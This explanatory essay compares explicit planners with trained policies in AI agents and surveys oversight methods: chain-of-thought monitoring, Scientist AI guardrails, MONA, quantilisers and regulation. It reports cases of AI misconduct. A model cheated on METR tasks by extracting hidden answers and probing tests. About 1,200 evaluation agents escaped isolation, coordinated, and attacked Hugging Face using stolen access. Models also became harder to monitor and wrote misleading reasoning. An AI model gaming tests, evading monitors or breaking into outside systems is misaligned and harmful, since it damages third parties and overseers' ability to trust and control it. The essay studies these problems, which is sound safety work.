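A language model can compare the predicted results of its options in words. For example, it might write that deleting a folder would break a program but renaming the folder would not, so it will rename the folder. But it can also write out a familiar procedure without predicting anything, or justify a choice it would have made anyway. Written reasoning is planning only if it compares predicted outcomes and the comparison determines the action.

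*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a model's actions follow its reasoning. The models had 50 chances to press buttons with unknown average payouts. A good strategy is to try the less familiar buttons before settling on one. The largest model, Gemma2 with 27 billion parameters, reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the button with the best results so far (the greedy choice) in 64 per cent of cases and the optimal button in only about a quarter.

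With ten buttons to choose from, the two larger models still tried more of them when they reasoned in writing (about 65 per cent) than when they did not (about 25 per cent). Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models on their own reasoning. After this training, the models explored more and their actions matched their reasoning more often.

The models were small and the tasks simple, so current agents may follow their reasoning much more closely. The effect of the training is more informative than the size of the gap, because it shows that reward training can move a language model closer to being a planner by making its actions depend more on its reasoning.

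### Language models as simulators

Designers can also program the planning loop themselves and use a language model as the world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several agents of this kind. WebDreamer has a language model predict the result of each candidate action on a web page, then takes the action whose predicted result is best. It works less well over longer horizons.

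SimuRA, another of these agents, describes the state of a web task in ordinary language and scores simulated high-level actions before carrying any out. It completed more tasks than an agent that wrote out its plan directly. A third system stores rules about what each action requires and changes. It plans by model-predictive control, using a language model to make predictions within those rules. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, this system has the highest reported success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

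These agents plan explicitly, but the same language model may both propose actions and predict their results. If the model mistakes a "send" button for a "save draft" button, it may propose pressing the button and then predict that nothing will be sent. The simulation then repeats the error instead of catching it.

Newer designs vary how far the agent looks ahead or train the model to look ahead itself. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) adjusts the number of imagined steps to balance the value of foresight against its unreliability and the computation it requires. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a model to summarise what is likely to happen and then use that summary to choose its action. The policy π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, z), where z is the predicted future. Training thus deliberately builds a form of planning into the policy.

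### Agents with a simulator they can choose to use

If language models were natural planners, they should benefit from a free and accurate simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the environment, where they could try an action before each real one. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles.

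| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available | Cases in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | Over 99% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. GPT-5 gained most on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent. When the researchers required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

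The simulator predicted the results of actions exactly, so its predictions did not cause the failures. Qian and colleagues found that the models often misread the results or kept replanning without making progress. They also found that cases with more simulator calls tended to end in failure, and that models used simulation to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. An explicit planner avoids these mistakes because its program specifies when to simulate and what to do with the scores.

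The test did not include Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model, GPT-5, dates from 2025. The models had instructions and examples for using the simulator but no training with it. Qian and colleagues suggest rewarding models for useful simulator calls. If that works, an agent could learn to plan explicitly without a programmer deciding when it should.

### A test score that depends on cheating

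How agents behave when they can cheat is more direct evidence of what they pursue. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its METR time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated (METR, 2026).

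| Treatment of cheating | Estimated METR time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

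The model was clearly willing to break the task's rules to pass. In Turner's terms, these examples are specification gaming, because the model looked for answers and test information without changing how METR scored it. They do not show that it valued the score for its own sake.

They also don't show how it came to cheat. It could have predicted that seeing the tests would help it pass, as a planner would, or it could have learned to look for hidden tests because doing so had earned rewards in training, without comparing outcomes each time. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. That fits habits that depend on context, but instructions could also change a planner's predictions about what will pass. METR designed the evaluation mainly to measure capability, so it did not distinguish between these possibilities.

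### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

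About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject calculated flags. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

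METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
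| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and instances of that same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. Almost all the rest were instances of an unreleased research model.

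The attack is closer to pursuing reward than the cheating in June was, because the agents were trying to manipulate the scoring process itself. However, evaluation scores don't normally feed back into training, so the agents were pursuing something that resembled reward. The attack also doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimiser, because many of these agents had impossible tasks and so never had to choose between reward and finishing the task honestly.

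Some of the written reasoning looks like explicit planning. One agent considered a trick that might fool the scorer. It was already more than 90 per cent confident in its calculated flag. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling its submission, so it decided not to use it. However the agent produced these estimates, it compared the likely results of both options before choosing.

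Other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something interesting. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. This looks more like following a group than weighing outcomes, although agents do not necessarily write down everything that affects their decisions.

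The agents also helped one another, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Some installed scripts that would send information about the scorer to the message board after their runs ended, at some risk to their own results. Others ran experiments that could make their own task impossible. A few reasoned that they had almost no chance of passing anyway, but others described their help as altruistic. One researcher noted that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain the help, but METR's investigation did not cover the question.

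Ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it could use a hijacked email account to contact the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it, even though the group was already using stolen access. This fits Byrnes's view that reward training weakens an agent's human decency, but safety training could also have taught the agent to object.

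The agents' mistake about the scorer shows that their beliefs about grading affected their behaviour. The same was true of the late o3 checkpoint in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. A planner trying to pass would have acted on such a belief, but so would a policy that had learned from many rewarded tasks to work out what a grader checks and satisfy it.

Running the agents again with different information might help distinguish planning from habit. If the agents had good reason to believe that the scorer accepted any correct flag, a planner trying to pass should submit its calculated flag immediately, whereas an agent acting on a fixed habit might keep probing the scorer. METR could not try this on the research model, which it did not have access to run.

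The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would examine this, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had strengthened the misconduct. Finding such runs would show that reward contributed, but investigators would still have to determine whether it had taught the agents to cheat out of habit or to plan for a passing score.

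## What designers can inspect and limit in each kind of agent

METR could read what the Hugging Face attackers had written but had to infer why they acted. An explicit planner should be easier to oversee, because people can examine its objective, world model and chosen plan before it acts. How much this helps depends on whether people can understand them.

### Reading a planner

The courier robot with a street map is close to ideal for inspection because it can print all 64 routes with their scores before it leaves the depot. An operator can see that the chosen route crosses the playground, find the scoring term that allowed this, and rerun the decision with a different weight.

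Much of this advantage disappears when the planner works in a learned representation space, as LeCun's would. Designers can still read the actions it proposes and the cost each term assigns to them. But the predicted states are lists of numbers, so people need a trained decoder or probe to interpret them, and it can recover only what the encoder kept. For example, in one version of Klindt and colleagues' experiment with a simulated arm, the representation predicted the first joint's angle fairly well but the second's hardly at all.

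Some cost terms are also easier to read than others. A limit on motor temperature takes one line of code. The critic is a trained network, so designers can see the cost it predicts for a state, but its output doesn't explain the prediction.

The robot plans again after every turn, so an operator who approves a route of three turns has approved only the first. Holding the robot to the approved route would let prediction errors pile up, but approving each new plan would delay every turn. A printed plan also shows only the dangers that the world model predicts.

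### Reading a trained policy

A trained policy has no line of code that specifies its objective. Designers can read the reward function used to train it, but CoinRun agents rewarded for touching a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. Designers can predict each choice from the values in a small Q-table. In a large network they can read every weight and activation, but they have to know what to look for, as the researchers who found plans in Sokoban networks did.

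Finding the relevant activity inside a network may not help an overseer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available reasoning models. When the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities, the researchers found evidence that some internal activity represented relevant information and influenced the result. Yet a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common verdict. In a second study, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses methods of governing AI systems in use, classifies monitoring internal activations as a method at the research stage.

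### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Language models also write out reasoning in words, known as a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning, its actions or both. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if the monitoring had been running.

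According to Davies and Bearman, such monitoring requires a model that needs written reasoning for complex tasks and writes it in language people can read. The text must also reflect the computation that produced the action. The monitor must then detect harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would from the actions alone.

Models now need written reasoning less. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a rough independent estimate, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes and possibly anywhere from eight minutes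 to an hour. A model with this ability could form a short plan without writing any of it down.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears.

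Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But at most lengths of reasoning, the monitors that read it did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the overall decline to Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

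OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning in this way may also be able to conceal it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as reassuring. Six months later, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

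OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade monitors, and Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. The results are therefore better evidence that a safeguard is weaker than that the model's intentions are worse.

Seeing more of a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by Astra. The monitoring model missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, so these figures cannot be treated as general estimates. The article also describes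 a 2025 Anthropic experiment with hints that changed models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, so these figures may exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning was.

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

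OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction and some changes in architecture help models reason without writing their reasoning down, while reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought as they scale.

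An explicit planner is clearly easier to oversee when its designers wrote the objective and the states in terms people use. A planner that works in a learned space loses much of this advantage. An overseer may learn more from a language model's written reasoning than from that planner's lists of numbers, but the model itself produces this record, and recent models put less in it.

### Scientist AI: a world model without an agent

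Because inspection has these limits, some researchers would restrict what the agent can do or which goals it learns. Yoshua Bengio would keep the world model and remove the agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing what those theories predict. The system gives probabilities and has no goal in the world.

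It could also act as a guardrail for an agent made by somebody else. Before the agent acts, the system would estimate

P(harm | a) = w₁ P(harm | a, theory 1) + w₂ P(harm | a, theory 2) + …

where the weights w measure how well each theory is supported. Suppose the courier robot wants to take a short cut. A theory with a weight of 0.9 puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 per cent, and a theory with a weight of 0.1 puts it at 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent blocks the short cut. A planner that trusted only the better-supported theory would have estimated 0.1 per cent and gone ahead.

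Considering many theories takes computation, and no system can consider them all. The guardrail also blocks some useful actions. Somebody must also define harm, the same difficulty designers face when guardrails are cost terms. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, not a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, with about $30 million from donors.

The proposed system makes predictions as an explicit planner does, but it does not choose actions. It can serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of both planners and trained policies.

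### Whether agents will outcompete tools

The idea of a capable system that only gives advice is older than Scientist AI. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could build very capable systems as tools. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive it.

Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools. His economic argument is that people slow the system down. If human review takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. A company that removes the reviewer can go faster, and the gain grows as the AI improves.

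Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next, so it learns more from the same resources. It can also act as a tool whenever action doesn't help, so in principle it never has to do worse than one. Branwen adds that a sufficiently intelligent tool may contain planners, which could discover dangerous instrumental goals.

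Using Scientist AI as a guardrail addresses part of the economic argument, because it doesn't have to replace the agent and can check an action much faster than a person can. Bengio and colleagues also expect their system to help design experiments. It could estimate how much people would learn from each experiment and leave the choice to them, which would recover some of the benefit that Branwen attributes to agency.

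These replies don't remove the incentive to run an agent with no guardrail. They also assume that a predictor can be highly capable without planning towards goals of its own, which Branwen rejects. Cohen and Hutter argue that a component trained only to predict has no incentive to take the outside world into account. Their argument gives the assumption some support, but nobody has tested it on a system like the one Bengio proposes.

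### MONA: approval in place of later reward

MONA, or myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a way of training an agent that leaves the foresight to an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its whole return, including rewards from a trick that the action made possible. MONA replaces the return with the immediate reward plus the overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

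rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

The courier robot's break-in at the dispatch computer, for example, took ten steps before it produced any reward. Under MONA, none of those steps earns immediate reward or approval, so training gives the robot no incentive to start.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
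| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes | Tests that were too easy to pass | Tests that reflected the task |
| A language model summarises a loan application without sensitive details, then decides on the loan, with rewards based on biased decisions | Summaries that still conveyed the sensitive details | No such hidden signal |
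| An agent in a grid world should push one box into a hole while a camera watches | It blocked the camera and pushed in more boxes | It pushed in one box |

MONA prevented these tricks without the researchers having to detect them. However, the language-model tasks had only two steps, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days. MONA also doesn't stop a trick that fits within one step, and the original incentive comes back if the overseer bases approval on eventual outcomes.

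The main drawback of MONA is lost ability, because an agent trained with it will not learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. This kind of training could therefore hold back the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for. In arguing for grounded rewards, they reject the premise that an overseer's foresight is good enough.

MONA is a method for trained policies, but a planner could imitate it by simulating one step and using the overseer's approval in place of a value function. If that approval came from a trained network, however, the planner would search for actions the network overrates, which is Turner's objection to agents that optimise an evaluator's ratings.

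### Quantilisers: choosing among ordinary actions

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, proposes an alternative to agents that maximise their objective. Her agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take, and ranks them by the objective. It then picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by its probability in the original distribution.

If p(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, discarding the rest of the distribution can raise it at most to p(a)/q. Summing over all actions, with harm never counted as negative, gives

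expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the objective. Suppose one in a million of the routes that human couriers take leads to a disaster costing $1 million, all other routes are harmless, and a faulty objective ranks the disastrous route first. The ordinary expected harm is then $1 per delivery. A maximiser that finds the disastrous route takes it every time, so its expected harm is $1 million per delivery. The quantiliser takes it at most once in 10,000 deliveries, so its expected harm is at most $100 per delivery.

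Designers could approximate this by training a policy to imitate couriers, sampling 1,000 routes from it, scoring them with a planner and choosing one at random from the best ten. Taking the best of 100 sampled routes satisfies the same bound, because it can't make any route more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be under the policy alone.

The bound is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from ordinary behaviour. A policy limited only to that same divergence could take the disastrous route about 38 per cent of the time.

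The guarantee weakens when the agent makes a series of choices. If the robot quantilises each of three turns separately, the factor becomes 100³, or one million, which in this example is large enough to allow a 100% chance of disaster. Choosing among whole routes keeps the factor at 100, but for a long and unfamiliar task there may be no ordinary plans to sample. The robot also gives up most plans that are better than anything people would normally do, because reaching them requires a smaller q, which loosens the bound.

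Quantilisation applies most directly to planners, and a trained policy can supply the ordinary actions. Critics deny that designers can obtain a distribution of ordinary actions safe enough that multiplying its risk by 100 would be acceptable. A network that imitates people imperfectly may act dangerously more often than they do, and the bound on risk is a multiple of the network's rate rather than the human one.

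### Legal limits on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell propose barring developers from building the most capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as, roughly, one designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. This definition covers both explicit planners and policies trained by reward over long horizons. They argue that testing cannot establish that a sufficiently capable agent is safe, because a realistic test may itself be dangerous, and the agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until it is over.

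Regulators would need to recognise such agents before anyone ran them. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) says the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues give is the amount of computation used in training.

A common estimate of a language model's training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate measures the amount of training, not whether the trained model plans. It also leaves out search done when the model is used, which can make up for less training, as in Jones's experiments with Hex. Osogami considers this a serious gap.

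Designers set an explicit planner's horizon as a number, so they can find it by reading the code. The training code for a policy also contains a horizon, but designers can't tell from it how far ahead the trained network looks, and planning inside the network is hard to detect.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions only after experience had shown that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The limit applies equally to planners and policies and requires no knowledge of their internals. But extending it to thousands of actions could take years. A single action can also start a program that runs much longer, as some of the Hugging Face attackers' scripts were meant to do. Osogami also assumes that developers can exclude individually harmful actions, which is difficult for an agent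 that can write and run any program.

Neither proposal has become law in the European Union or at the federal level in the United States. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the provider to supply documentation, among other duties. The Act doesn't ban long-term planning agents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied on training computation, but President Trump later revoked it.

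A ban would deprive society of whatever good such agents could do, and would work only if developers in other countries faced similar limits. LeCun rejects the main premise of a ban, because he expects trial and error and tests in isolated systems to make capable planners safe. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on isolation alone, because it began inside an evaluation that OpenAI had meant to contain.
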